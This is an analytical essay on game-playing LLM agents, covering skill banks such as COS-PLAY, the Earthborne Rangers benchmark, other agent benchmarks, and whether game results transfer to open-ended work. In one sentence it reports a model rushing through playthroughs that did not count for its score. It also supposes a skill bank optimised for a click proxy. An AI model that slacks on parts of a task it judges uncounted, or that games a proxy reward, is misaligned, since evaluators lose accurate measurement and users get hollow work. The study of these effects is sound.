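In the game 2048, the fine-tuned player scored 517 without skills and only 65 with the final bank, which had developed alongside a different player. COS-PLAY's own player scored 1,589 with that bank. The skills therefore did not help every player. Wu and colleagues explain the drop by saying that a player and a bank that develop separately are suited to different situations, so the retrieved skills often do harm.

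The pattern is less clear in other games. The final bank raised the fine-tuned player's Candy Crush score from 356 to 554 but made little difference in Super Mario Bros. or Tetris.

The two GRPO rows are harder to interpret because the paper describes the player in them only as "the GRPO decision agent". It could be a separate player trained without co-evolution, or COS-PLAY's finished player tested with its bank removed or replaced.

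If the version without a bank was a separate player, it is a weak control. Its mean score was 360, below the untrained model's 380, and in Candy Crush it scored less than a third of what the untrained model did. Reinforcement learning that rewards points shouldn't normally make a player this much worse at earning them, so the training was probably unstable or badly tuned. The version with the first bank did even worse. COS-PLAY beat both players, which shows that it avoided whatever went wrong with them, but a well-trained player with no bank or a fixed one might have scored much higher than they did. The player without a bank presumably also lost the bonus for satisfying contracts, so it would differ from COS-PLAY in both reward and prompt.

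If it was COS-PLAY's own player, the results for 2048 make a complete two-by-two comparison:

| | First bank | Final bank |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned player | 386 | 65 |
| Player after joint training | 152 | 1,589 |

Replacing the first bank with the final one lowers the fine-tuned player's score by 321 points and raises the jointly trained player's by 1,437. The 1,758-point difference between these effects measures how closely the jointly trained player and its bank have adapted to each other. It is not strong evidence that the two are especially well matched, because a player trained just as long with a fixed bank might have adapted to that bank equally well.

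Such a close fit can become a problem when the bank changes after training. In *Evolving Together, Failing Apart*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) list COS-PLAY among eight methods that tend to keep a change to the bank if it helps the current player. For four of the other seven methods, they froze the trained player and edited its skills. In the worst case for each player, success fell by 5 to 13 percentage points, erasing 52% to 93% of the gain from the bank.

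Some of those edits replaced correct advice with wrong advice, which should hurt any player that follows its skills. Rewording the skills without changing their meaning also hurt, which is more worrying. It lowered one player's success rate by 10.9 points, from 50.3%, in ScienceWorld, a text game of simple science experiments. Sensitivity to edits also grew during training in five of the six settings that Feng and colleagues examined. Even with the worst edits, every player did better with its bank than without one. Feng and colleagues did not test COS-PLAY, but its results in 2048 fit the same pattern.

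### What the reuse figures count

Wu and colleagues also report how often each skill recurs in the recorded games. A segment is a stretch of play that the skill-bank agent labeled, and a clause is one state change in a contract.

| Game | Skills | Segments | Segments for the most common skill | Average segments per skill | Clauses per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2048 | 13 | 593 | 236 | 45.6 | 0.92 |
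| Tetris | 6 | 295 | 190 | 49.2 | 4.67 |
| Candy Crush | 6 | 203 | 78 | 33.8 | 13.67 |
| Super Mario Bros. | 20 | 281 | 74 | 14.1 | 7.55 |
| Avalon | 16 | 479 | 125 | 29.9 | 4.40 |
| Diplomacy | 64 | 814 | 45 | 12.7 | 6.52 |

They take these numbers as a sign that the system learns reusable skills instead of memorising particular games. The labels recur often, but the segmentation adapter earns reward for assigning high-reward segments to existing skills, so training raises the counts. A segment can also match a skill that the player never retrieved.

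The contracts in 2048 contain less than one clause on average, so many of them specify no state change. Yet COS-PLAY has its largest gain over GPT-5.4 in that game, so a precise account of what each skill does is unlikely to be what helped the player there. In Tetris, one skill accounts for 64% of all segments, which is as ambiguous as a high Gini coefficient.

### Skills that work like a timetable

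In the recorded Diplomacy games, the player first changed skills, from Explore to Set up, at step 5 in all 28 episodes, whatever the position. Wu and colleagues conclude that the player relies mainly on the step number when it switches. Later changes varied more. In half the episodes, the player moved on to Defend, at step 11.6 on average, and in three it moved to Attack instead because it had few centres.

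Changing skills on a timetable can still help, because in many of the weaker games the player got stuck repeatedly ordering one unit to support another, and a new skill at step 5 at least gives it a different aim. But successful and unsuccessful games both had two or three changes of skill, so the changes alone don't explain success. The player's habits may matter more, since it chose the first action on its list in 82% of steps in successful games and 90% in failures.

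In Candy Crush, the player also switches skills at regular intervals. In the game that the paper analyses in detail, it alternates between Optimize, which prepares the board, and Clear, which collects points. It switches after the first five moves, then after every six until move 41, and keeps Clear for the last nine. If the player chose skills according to the board, we would expect the intervals to be much less regular.

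That game also gives a flattering picture of the system. It is COS-PLAY's best, with 806 points, and the paper compares it with GPT-5.4's median game, which scored 547. The gap between those games is 47%, while the gap between the two systems' averages is 22%. Wu and colleagues credit a 62-point chain reaction on step 28 to five moves of preparation. They may be right, but new candies fall after every match, and the highest-scoring game in a set is likely to be one of the luckiest. Comparing many games from the same starting boards would show whether preparation leads to larger chains. A better clue to preparation is that COS-PLAY kept each skill for 6.6 moves on average, while GPT-5.4 changed its declared strategy every 3.1 moves.

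The paper also suggests that skills protect the player from heavy losses in Diplomacy, because COS-PLAY never fell below three supply centres in the case-study games, while GPT-5.4 sometimes fell to one. But COS-PLAY faced GPT-5-mini opponents in at least one of those games. In the main evaluation, against GPT-5.4, COS-PLAY's Austria finished with an average of 2.22 centres, fewer than the three it starts with.

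### Three systems that let different parts learn

Other groups have trained players alongside skills but divided the work differently. *SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained small neural networks to play Craftax, one for each skill, while a language model wrote and corrected the skill descriptions. *SkillRL* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on household chores, shopping and search questions, with skills written by OpenAI's o3. *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents SAGE, which trains one 32-billion-parameter model both to write skills and to use them in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps for messaging, payments, music and so on.

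| System | What training changes | How the skills change | Most relevant ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| COS-PLAY | The player and the skill-bank agent | The skill-bank agent revises them after each round | Different banks for the same player |
| SCALAR | A small network for each skill | An untrained language model corrects their descriptions | No corrections: diamond success falls from 88.2% to 67.3% |
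| SkillRL | The player | An untrained o3 adds skills after failures | No new skills: ALFWorld success falls from 89.9% to 84.4% |
| SAGE | One model that writes and uses skills | The model writes them as it works | Empty library: success in whole scenarios falls from 60.7% to 54.8% |

SCALAR gives the clearest evidence that experience can correct a skill. Its language model reads the Craftax manual and states what each skill requires and produces. It first estimated that a player needs 19 wood, 11 stone and 3 iron before looking for a diamond, but 9, 5 and 1 are enough. Once a network starts to succeed, the language model examines ten successful attempts and corrects its description of the skill. The ablation in the table also removes saved game states, but removing those alone did not change diamond success. All figures are averages over five training runs.

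Zabounidis and colleagues then changed the recipes after training. When an iron pickaxe required two iron instead of one, the system collected a diamond in 5.4% of games without corrections and 86.1% with them. When they instead changed the recipe for an iron sword, which isn't needed to collect a diamond, success stayed at about 87% with or without corrections.

Because of this focus on one goal, SCALAR entered the dungeon less often, in 58% of games compared with 77% to 97% for networks that earned rewards for every achievement and so learned to fight along the way. SCALAR's language model also never trains, so its results can't show whether an LLM player should learn together with its skill bank.

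SkillRL comes closer to answering that question. Every five training steps, o3 analyzes failures in the kinds of task where the player succeeds less than 40% of the time, and adds at most three skills to the bank. The bank grew from 55 skills to 100. Keeping it fixed lowered success by 5.5 points on ALFWorld and 2.4 points on WebShop. The full system beat plain GRPO by 12.3 points on ALFWorld, so the new skills account for less than half of that lead. Some of the rest may come from the 7,500 o3 demonstrations that SkillRL's player trained on first, since plain GRPO had none.

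Which model wrote the skills mattered more than whether the bank kept growing. When the 7-billion-parameter player wrote its own skills, it succeeded on only 42.5% of ALFWorld tasks. Kimi K2.5, a far larger model, reached 88.5% with its own skills and 91.4% with o3's. Xia and colleagues infer that a model must be fairly capable to learn from skills it writes itself. COS-PLAY's small model also writes its own skills, but it first trains on games played by GPT-5.4.

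SAGE uses reward to connect writing a skill with using it later. The model works through two similar tasks in a row, starting with an empty library, and any skill it writes in the first is available in the second. If $r^1$ and $r^2$ are the ordinary rewards for the two tasks, with 1 for complete success, then its training rewards are

$$R^1 = r^1 + u\,\mathbf{1}[r^1 = 1]\,\mathbf{1}[r^2 = 1], \qquad R^2 = r^2 + u\,\mathbf{1}[r^2 = 1],$$

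where $u$ is 1 if the second task uses a skill from the first and 0 otherwise. If both tasks succeed and the model reuses a skill, each earns 2 instead of 1. The work of writing the skill thus earns credit for a benefit that comes only in the next task. Without the bonus, the share of scenarios in which the model completed all three related tasks fell from 60.7% to 55.4%.

A model that started from the same demonstrations as SAGE but trained with plain GRPO completed 51.2% of scenarios. SAGE completed 54.8% with an empty library and 60.7% with its skills. Reusing skills during the test therefore accounts for about 5.9 points of SAGE's 9.5-point lead, and the other 3.6 may come from what the model learned in training. For single tasks, the library hardly changed the success rate (72.0% against 71.4%) but cut the average number of steps from 16.0 to 12.1.

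These results depend on tasks that closely resemble each other, because all three tasks in an AppWorld scenario have similar instructions. Each new chain of tasks starts with an empty library, so training improves the model's ability to write skills but does not build a lasting skill bank.

### What a decisive test would include

A higher score after joint training could come from a better bank, a better player or a closer fit between them. The survey *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026) makes a similar complaint about training with task rewards, which can leave it unclear whether the skills or the model improved. To find out, an experimenter could start several players from the same fine-tuned model, give them equal amounts of play and computation, and vary only what is allowed to change:

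| Condition | Player | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| No bank | Trains | None |
| Fixed bank | Trains | Stays as it was at the start |
| Frozen player | Stays as it was at the start | Changes after every round |
| Separate stages | Trains before or after the bank changes | Changes before or after the player trains |
| One refresh | Trains | Changes once, halfway through |
| Co-evolution | Trains | Changes after every round |

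Other systems have tried parts of this design. In *ReSkill* (2026), training the player and skills simultaneously scored 10.4 points higher on ALFWorld than developing the skills first, and 18.5 points higher than training the player first. On search questions, the order changed scores by only about 2 points. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) reports that freezing the skills lowered overall scores on tool-use tests by 2.3 points, and that stopping its models from co-evolving lowered them by 3.2.

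In *SkillCycle* (2026), players trained with a repeatedly revised skill bank beat those trained with a fixed one by 5.0 points on ALFWorld and 11.5 on WebShop when tested without their skills. They beat players whose bank had been refreshed only once by 1.3 and 1.8 points. Most of the benefit may therefore come from replacing a poor first bank, and the player and the bank may have little need to keep adapting to each other.

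The experimenter should repeat each condition in several independent training runs and test every player on seeds that were not used to train it or build its bank.

With several runs, players can also swap banks. Let $J(i, j)$ be the score of the player from run $i$ with the bank from run $j$. If $J(i, j)$ is nearly as high as $J(i, i)$, the skills in bank $j$ are useful to another player. If it is much lower, each player has probably adapted to the conventions and wording of its own bank. Rewording a bank without changing its meaning would help separate the effect of wording from that of conventions.

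COS-PLAY also needs a control that tests whether a fixed schedule would work as well as its skill bank. In Diplomacy, the experimenter could replace the skill bank with a fixed instruction to scout until step 5, then expand, then defend from about step 12, and train a player with that instruction for just as long. If this player did as well as COS-PLAY, segmenting games and learning contracts would have added little beyond a schedule.

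COS-PLAY did best in 2048, where points come quickly and the player doesn't have to complete a chain of subgoals. A text version of Craftax would be a better test because it has such a chain and its subgoals recur. The experimenter could also change a recipe after training, as in SCALAR, and count how many games it takes to recover when only the bank changes, when only the player trains, and when both adapt.

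## Learning from repeated play without retraining

COS-PLAY's player improved partly because training changed its weights. Most people who use a frontier model can't retrain it, so their agents have to carry what they learn from one game to the next as text or code. Keeping the full history in the prompt works at first, but the history of several long games soon exceeds the model's context window.

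Agents can get around this limit by writing notes in files and reading them in later games. When the history reaches a set length, the harness can also replace it with a summary, which is known as compaction. An agent that plays by writing code can save its programs and edit them before the next game.

A note such as "deal with the predators before travelling" is much like an entry in a skill bank, because the agent writes it once and can follow it whenever the situation recurs. But the note counts as reused only if the agent reads it in a later game and plays differently as a result.

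### Ten games of Earthborne Rangers

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a benchmark that tests whether agents improve without retraining as they repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game about exploring a wilderness. The game consists almost entirely of cards, so poor vision shouldn't hold an agent back.

The player builds a deck of 24 cards before each playthrough. Fatigue, the game's version of damage, removes cards from the top of the deck, and an in-game day ends when the deck runs out. The cards therefore serve as the player's health, time and resources at once. According to Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), an expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and gets about 15 rounds a day, while a random player takes 3.5 fatigue per round and gets only about five rounds.

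A playthrough covers the first five days of a campaign that normally lasts 20 to 25, and takes an experienced person two to four hours. It has 21 objectives, which are missions, rewards and notable events. A standard run has ten playthroughs, and the agent's score is the better of its last two. The agent knows this, so it can use the first eight to explore. It isn't given a list of the objectives, so it has to discover them.

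The harness supplies the rules, a tool for looking up cards, a map and a folder for notes. For most models, it compacts the history when it reaches 250,000 tokens. This happens several times in a single playthrough, so an agent needs good notes or summaries to finish even one game well.

### Separating learning from starting ability

A high score on the tenth playthrough may owe nothing to the first nine, so Epoch runs the same model again with only two playthroughs and tells it to score as high as possible immediately. The ablated learning score is the difference between the two results:

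$$L = \operatorname{mean}\big[\max(s_9, s_{10})\big] - \operatorname{mean}\big[\max(s'_1, s'_2)\big].$$

$s_9$ and $s_{10}$ are the scores from the last two playthroughs of a full run, $s'_1$ and $s'_2$ are the scores from a two-playthrough run, and each mean is over repeated runs. A model that averages 12 objectives in the last two playthroughs of full runs and 11 in two-playthrough runs has a learning score of 1, while a model that averages 8 and 3 plays worse but has a learning score of 5.

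It matters that both sides of the comparison use the better of two playthroughs, because comparing the better of two with a single first attempt would make an agent that never learned seem to improve. If the agent's scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 objectives, the better of two would average about 1.7 objectives above its typical score.

Both playthroughs in the separate short run count, so the agent has a reason to try hard in each. Comparing the first and last playthroughs of the same run would avoid the need for a separate run, but an agent has little reason to try hard in playthroughs that don't count. In one of Epoch's early runs of 30 playthroughs, Gemini 3.1 Pro ended playthroughs 21 to 24 as quickly as possible to reach the scored ones.

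A model that finds the best strategy immediately gets a learning score near zero, and one that already achieves 18 objectives can gain at most 3. The score is noisy because Epoch now repeats each condition only five times. If results varied between runs with a standard deviation of 3 objectives, the difference between conditions would have a margin of error of more than 4 objectives.

### From flat scores to a gain of five objectives

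When Epoch published the benchmark in July 2026, the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed roughly flat over 30 playthroughs, far below the 20 objectives that an experienced player had achieved. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but only because they started higher.

The agents kept making the same tactical mistakes. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 fatigue per round, often because they pursued objectives before dealing with nearby threats. They also explored few decks, although Epoch estimates that the strongest deck might allow twice as many objectives as the weakest. A coarse count gives 32 types of deck. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as the newer Opus 4.8.

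When Epoch gave the agents a strategy guide by an experienced player, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. This suggests that the agents would have had trouble acting on even much better notes than their own. Epoch later wrote a more detailed guide with a recommended deck and step-by-step instructions, which helped more.

To see how people learn the game, Epoch recruited 15 participants from its benchmark creators' personal and professional networks. They had varied experience with games and played on a text-based website with nearly the same information as the agents. Epoch paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, plus a 25% bonus for a score of at least 10, which it described at the time as "better than AI", and another 25% for a score of at least 15. Participants could stop before ten playthroughs if they declared in advance that their next two would count. Epoch excluded two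 people who dropped out early. The best participant completed all 21 objectives.

The comparison is useful, but the 13 participants were acquaintances of the researchers, not a representative sample of players. Epoch also had to measure human learning differently, because a person can't forget the game and start again with only two playthroughs. It subtracted the better of each participant's first two scores from the better of their last two. This could exaggerate human learning if people treated their early games as practice, although Epoch reviewed the transcripts and found that they had tried in earnest.

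Scores rose sharply in September. With the release of GPT-6 Astra, Epoch began to see frontier models score above the median person on average and occasionally match the best person. This is evidence that the models play better, which could be because they start stronger, learn more or both.

The learning scores also rose. In July, they were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, in one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other frontier models completed between two and three more. Because there were few runs, the gain of five is much stronger evidence of learning than a gain of two.

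In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. That is hard to reconcile with Opus 5.5's earlier gain, unless Opus 5.5 improved that much only in a particular setting. Either way, Epoch's July finding that models don't improve with practice no longer holds.

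### The card that made the game too easy

In its first results, Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single card, according to a summary on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. The card let a player bypass much of the planning that Epoch wanted to test, including managing fatigue and travelling efficiently. The best human participant had also exploited the card, while earlier models had used it without realising its full potential.

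On 22 September, Epoch removed the card from the game and from all the reference material. Astra's published score comes from the version without it.

The main argument for the ban is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. With the card available, a model could score high just by finding what Epoch calls "one weird trick". The ban also delays saturation. Epoch found that removing the card had no significant effect on the scores of several other frontier models, so their older results should still be comparable.

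On the other hand, Astra broke no rules. People who play a card game repeatedly learn that some cards are far stronger than they look, and a benchmark that removes each winning strategy could end up testing whether agents play the way its designers expected. The ban also makes the comparison with humans less fair. The human participants finished in August, when they could still use the card, so the best human score of 21 and the new AI scores come from different versions of the game.

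How much learning the ban removes depends on when Astra found the trick. If Astra used the card just as well in two-playthrough runs, it probably recognised the card's strength from the text, and the ban removes little learning. If it usually needed several games, the ban removes one of the clearest cases of learning in the benchmark. Epoch plans to keep testing new models with the card as a secondary condition, so running that condition with both two and ten playthroughs would settle the question.

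### Criticism from outside auditors

Epoch hired Generality Labs, which audits benchmarks, to review the original version in July. The auditors praised the game but concluded that the benchmark "frustrates and weakens itself" as a test of continual learning, because its setup might prevent agents from showing what they can do. They also found a bug in the game engine, which Epoch fixed.

Their central point was that agents could carry knowledge between games only through notes and compaction summaries. They suggested turning off each one to see what it contributed. Epoch replied that the game would be impractical without them, and offered its two-playthrough runs as an approximation of that test. Those runs show how much the agent gains from eight extra games, but not whether the gain comes from notes or summaries. A more direct test would be to give the notes from a finished run to a fresh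 copy of the model and let it play only twice. If the copy did nearly as well as the original, the notes would account for most of the learning.

The auditors also found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. They recommended making agents reorganise their notes regularly, warning them before compaction and compacting only at natural breaks in the game. Epoch declined because it considers organising notes and coping with compaction part of the ability it wants to measure. This is reasonable for measuring how well agents learn without special help, but it means a low score can't show whether an agent failed to work out a lesson or worked it out and lost it.

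Compaction settings can change scores by as much as learning does. GPT-5.5 completed about 2.8 more objectives when the harness compacted its history at 250,000 tokens than when the harness let the history fill most of the context window, while Claude Fable 5 completed about 2.5 fewer. The auditors suggested using the same compaction method for every model. Epoch found this compelling but kept each provider's own method, since people would normally use the models that way.

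Finally, the auditors asked for many more playthroughs. Epoch tried runs of 18 playthroughs but dropped them in September because they cost much more and had little effect. That decision may be worth revisiting, since a model that gains five objectives from 10 playthroughs might gain more from 18.

### Testing memory and knowledge directly

EBR-bench measures learning only by the final score. *AgentOdyssey* adds direct tests of what an agent remembers, what it has learned about the world and how widely it explores. A language model generates the places, objects, characters and rules of each text adventure, so existing guides are of little help. The world never resets, so an agent has to learn within one long game.

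The main test game has 18 areas, 83 types of object and a main quest with 24 stages. Some of its rules are hidden. For example, enemies are stronger just after midnight, and a player can learn this only by noticing when attacks become more frequent and do more damage.

Multiple-choice questions about recipes, locations and rules test the agent's world knowledge before and after play. Other questions are about what the agent did, such as where it dropped an object. The benchmark also counts how many types of object the agent picked up and how many of the 22 available actions it tried.

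These are the results for GPT-5 after 500 steps with different kinds of memory:

| Memory | Quest stages | World knowledge | Memory of own actions | Tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32% | 21% | 1,062 |
| Last 5 steps | 1 | 41% | 59% | 2,363 |
| Last 20 steps | 1 | 50% | 38% | 6,818 |
| Skill library based on Voyager | 1 | 40% | 43% | 1,385 |
| Last 5 steps and 5 retrieved entries | 2 | 57% | 47% | 3,380 |
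| Full history | 3 | 71% | 92% | 51,857 |

With its full history, GPT-5 learned a good deal about the world, since it had scored 37% on those questions before play. But it used about 26 million tokens over the game, compared with 1.7 million for the agent with retrieved entries. Claude Opus 4.6 completed five stages with its full history, and a human player completed nine.

The quest results are small whole numbers from one game, so the difference between one stage and two may be chance. The questions about past actions also depend on what each agent did. Another version of GPT-5 scored 73% on them without picking up any objects, probably because it had done so little that it had less to remember. The world-knowledge test is a fairer comparison because its questions come from the game's data.

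The separate tests help explain why an agent's progress stalls. GPT-5 acquired only 18 of the 83 object types, even with its full history. Agents often ignored items unrelated to their current quest, though they later needed some of them to make other things. Full-history agents also kept repeating invalid actions even when the error messages from earlier attempts were still in their prompts, so missing information can't explain those failures.

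The game includes pens and paper so that players can write down recipes. None of the agents learned to do this. An agent with its full history may not need to, because its prompt already contains every recipe it has seen. But an agent that sees only its last five steps may have no other way to remember a recipe. The models in these tests are older than those that improved on EBR-bench, so current models might do better.

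*AgentOdyssey* also shows why changing the weights during play doesn't always help. In a simpler game, the small model Qwen3-4B completed seven quest stages when it trained on its own recent steps, and six when it only kept those steps in its prompt. But training lowered its world-knowledge score from 9% to 4%, while the version with fixed weights improved to 26%. Training probably damaged the model's general ability to answer questions.

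### Revising a program between rounds

An agent that plays through code can store what it has learned in the program itself. In LLM Skirmish (2026), five models each write a program that commands an army in a strategy game, where the aim is to destroy the opponent's base. Each tournament has five rounds, and every model plays every other model once per round. Between rounds, the models can read their match logs and revise their programs.

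A change in win rate between rounds is a poor measure of learning here, because the opponents are revising their programs too. If all five models improved equally, their win rates would stay the same. LLM Skirmish therefore collected all 125 programs from five tournaments and had each one play every other, for 7,750 simulated matches, so that the first and last versions faced the same set of opponents.

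Average win rates rose between the first and fifth rounds by 20% for Claude Opus 4.5, 16% for GLM 4.7, 7% for GPT-5.2 and 6% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Gemini 3 Pro had the best programs in round one, with a 70% win rate, but averaged only 15% over the other four rounds. Its first programs were short and attacked early. It then read more of the match logs into its prompt than any other model, and LLM Skirmish suggests that the extra text made its later programs worse. A simple safeguard would be to keep the old program unless the new one beat it in practice matches.

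The four gains may not all come from experience, since a second draft can be better than the first even without feedback. To measure what the match logs contribute, an experimenter could have some models revise their programs for five rounds without seeing any results.

In the newer *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, McPheeters (2026) gave each of several current models an hour to write a program that plays StarCraft and improve it through practice games against fixed opponents. GPT-6 Astra scored highest but won only 7% of its games against three of the best programs written by people. The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest opponents. Practice may well have helped, but a model that was better at programming would also have a working program sooner and have more time to practise.

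### Improving a route the agent already has

*SpeedrunBench* measures improvement by how quickly an agent can reach a goal. In its offline tests, the agent writes or edits a complete list of button presses, and the game plays them back. The agent finds out which frame it finished on, or that it failed. It has 200 turns and keeps its fastest route. It starts with a working route in one condition and has to find its own in the other.

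Starting from an existing route put the stronger models at a disadvantage. On a level of the platform game SuperTux, eleven models began with the same route of 9,498 frames, and the best result after 200 turns was 8,412 frames, an improvement of 11%. Without a starting route, eight of the models finished in 1,844 to 2,405 frames. The other three reached the goal only when they were given the route.

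According to the paper, agents made only small changes to the supplied route and so kept most of its slow path. An agent that uses notes or a skill bank could have the same problem if it keeps refining its first workable strategy instead of looking for a better one. Agents improved more when they could test up to 200 versions in a single turn. With that many tests, GLM 5.2 came close to the world record on the first level of Super Mario Land, despite starting from a slow human route.

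How much an agent can improve a route also depends on how bad the route is to begin with. Kimi K3 shortened a Pokémon Blue route by 24.4%, largely by avoiding a defeat that had greatly delayed the original player. In Tuxemon, a similar but less famous game, the best model shortened its route by only 5.9%. The paper attributes this gap to what models had learned about Pokémon in training, but the starting routes also differed. The Pokémon route contained two defeats, which were obvious mistakes to remove, while the Tuxemon route came from a script. Starting from a nearly optimal route through Super Mario Bros., GPT-5.6 Sol saved only three of 18,834 frames.

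Improving a route is a different ability from playing well. Kimi K3 made the largest gain on the Pokémon route, but it got stuck early in the game when it had to play from screenshots. The saved route may also be useless on any other level. To test whether the agent learned anything more general, an experimenter could give it a new level with the same kinds of obstacles and compare its performance with that of a copy that never practised on the first level.

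## Do results from games carry over to open-ended work?

Most researchers who test agents in games hope to learn something about work outside games, such as running a research project or planning an exhibition. That work is open-ended, meaning it has no fixed list of goals, no closed set of rules and no final score.

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes and colleagues (2024) call a system open-ended if, from an observer's point of view, it keeps producing things that are both novel and learnable. Its later products must surprise the observer, but they must also become easier to predict as the observer sees more of the earlier ones. A program that kept inventing new strategies for Go could qualify, even though Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. The rest of this section is about open-ended settings rather than open-ended systems.

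Whether a game score is evidence of ability in open-ended work is a question of construct validity. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and recommended that designers define the ability they want to measure, choose tasks that represent it and justify the link between the two. A score in 2048 is a valid measure of skill at the game, but calling it a measure of long-term planning needs more justification, especially since a player can earn many of the points with little foresight.

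### What a game supplies

Suppose a small museum asks an agent to help attract more visitors, and the agent learns skills the way COS-PLAY does. The agent would lack many things that COS-PLAY relies on.

The agent would have no settled goal. More visitors could mean more tourists, more school groups or more people who come back, and the director may not know which she wants until she sees a plan. COS-PLAY rewards its player for choosing skills during which it earns many points. Without a goal there are no points, so the system can't identify which skills are useful. If its developers count clicks on the museum's website instead, the skill bank will fill with skills for getting clicks.

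The rules would not be closed either. A COS-PLAY contract checks a skill against a list of facts such as "Serbia is open", and outside a game the fact that matters may not be on the list. Suppose the contract for a skill that invites schools requires only that the invitations go out. If the schools move to a booking website and stop reading their emails, the skill will stop working but still pass its contract every time.

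Open-ended work would also have no automatic score, so a person or a model would have to judge the results. Suppose a fifth of the agent's plans are good, and the judge accepts 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Out of 100 plans, the judge would accept 18 good ones and 16 bad ones, so almost half of the skills added to the bank would come from bad plans. Human experts might make fewer mistakes, but COS-PLAY played 700 training episodes of Diplomacy, and grading that many plans at half an hour each would take 350 hours.

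Open-ended work is also hard to restart, which is a problem because GRPO compares several attempts at the same task from the same starting point. The museum can't run eight advertising campaigns in one town and reset the town after each. Running them in eight different towns would make the comparison less fair, since a campaign might do well only because its town has more tourists. Mistakes would also have lasting effects, since a school that has received confusing invitations may ignore later ones.

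Finally, an experimenter can pick a game in which the agent needs wood in every episode, but can't make the museum's subgoals recur. In the published Diplomacy example, COS-PLAY creates a new skill only after collecting 12 similar stretches of play. At that threshold, if the museum applies for one grant a month, the agent would take a year to create a skill for grant applications.

Games also repeat on a schedule. COS-PLAY's Diplomacy player always stopped scouting at step 5. That can work when every episode starts from the same map and lasts at most 20 phases, but a project of unknown length has no fixed step at which scouting should end.

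Real tasks vary in how closely they resemble games. A programmer fixing a bug often has a clear goal, a test suite that gives an automatic score and a way to undo every change. Results from games should therefore carry over more easily to fixing bugs than to running a museum.

### Three claims that need different evidence

The statement that game results "carry over" can mean at least three things:

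| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Models that do well in games also do well elsewhere | Scores for many models on both games and other work |
| Training on games improves other abilities | The same model tested before and after, with a control trained on something else |
| A method that wins in games also wins elsewhere | The same methods compared in both settings |

*Lmgame Bench* shows that one of the first two can hold without the other. Across eight models, Hu and colleagues found that Sokoban rankings correlated strongly with rankings on mathematics and coding tests. But when they trained a model on Sokoban, its score on school maths problems hardly changed, and its score on a coding test that involved writing database queries fell from 25.0% to 17.5%.

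Conversely, playing poker might teach a small model to reason more carefully even if poker scores were useless for ranking larger models. A developer couldn't use either finding to decide whether to give an agent a skill bank, because that requires comparing agents with and without one on the work in question.

### Do good players do well elsewhere?

Hu and colleagues ranked eight models on 20 established benchmarks in areas such as factual knowledge, physics, mathematics, coding and vision. They compared these rankings with the models' rankings in games, leaving Super Mario Bros. out of the main analysis because its scores varied so much. Rankings in Tetris and 2048 correlated most strongly with those on puzzle tests, Candy Crush with coding and Ace Attorney with language.

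Eight models is a very small sample for this purpose. A rank correlation across them has to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level. Comparing five games with 20 benchmarks gives 100 correlations, so we would expect about five to reach that threshold by chance even if no game were related to any benchmark.

Hu and colleagues also tried to predict each game's ranking from the models' rankings in five areas. Their formula had six fitted numbers (five weights and a constant) for eight models, so a close fit is unsurprising. The weights also depend heavily on which areas are included. In one version, coding and mathematics had the largest weights for Tetris, at 2.2 and 2.0. When knowledge and puzzles replaced language and physics, the weights were 6.6 for puzzles, 0.5 for coding and almost zero for mathematics. We therefore can't conclude from these weights that Tetris mainly tests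 mathematics and coding.

The published table of rankings also seems to contain a labelling error. Rank 1 is labelled as best, yet GPT-4o is first and o3 seventh on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition. Reversing the scale would put Claude 3.5 Sonnet first, which is no more believable. The analysis may have used the correct data, but anyone relying on these correlations should recompute them.

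A larger sample would not remove a more basic problem, which is that a general factor can make almost any two tests correlate. Some models are bigger, newer or better trained than others, and so do better at nearly everything. Suppose a model's score in a game, $X$, and its score on another test, $Y$, both depend on its general ability $F$:

$$X = aF + \sqrt{1-a^2}\,u, \qquad Y = bF + \sqrt{1-b^2}\,v.$$

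Here $F$, $u$ and $v$ are independent and each has a variance of 1. $u$ and $v$ each stand for everything specific to one test, including luck. The correlation between the two scores is $ab$. If $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.9$, the scores correlate at 0.72, even though the game and the test share only the general ability.

The eight models in the study make this explanation especially plausible. Five were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and three were not. With the harness, the reasoning models scored between 2.3 and 8.0 in Sokoban, while the other three all scored zero. If two tests both ranked the five reasoning models above the other three but ordered the models randomly within each group, their rank correlation would still average 0.71. Much of the relationship between Sokoban and mathematics scores could therefore reflect whether a model reasons at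 length, which helps with both.

To find out whether a game measures something more specific, we could remove the general factor by calculating a partial correlation:

$$r_{XY \cdot F} = \frac{r_{XY} - r_{XF}\, r_{YF}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{XF}^2)(1-r_{YF}^2)}}.$$

In the example above, the result is zero. A clearly positive value would be some evidence that the game and the test share something beyond general ability. The measure of general ability should exclude both the game and the test, and the sample should include many models of similar strength.

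The results from *Orak* suggest that a model's rank can change even within one game. In StarCraft II, the small open model Minitron-8B lost every game against the built-in opponents, while GPT-4o won every game. But when models played each other, the two finished in the same group, behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each pair played only once, so luck may explain part of this. Still, a ranking that depends on the opponent is a weak basis for predicting which models would do well at office work.

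### Does training on games improve other abilities?

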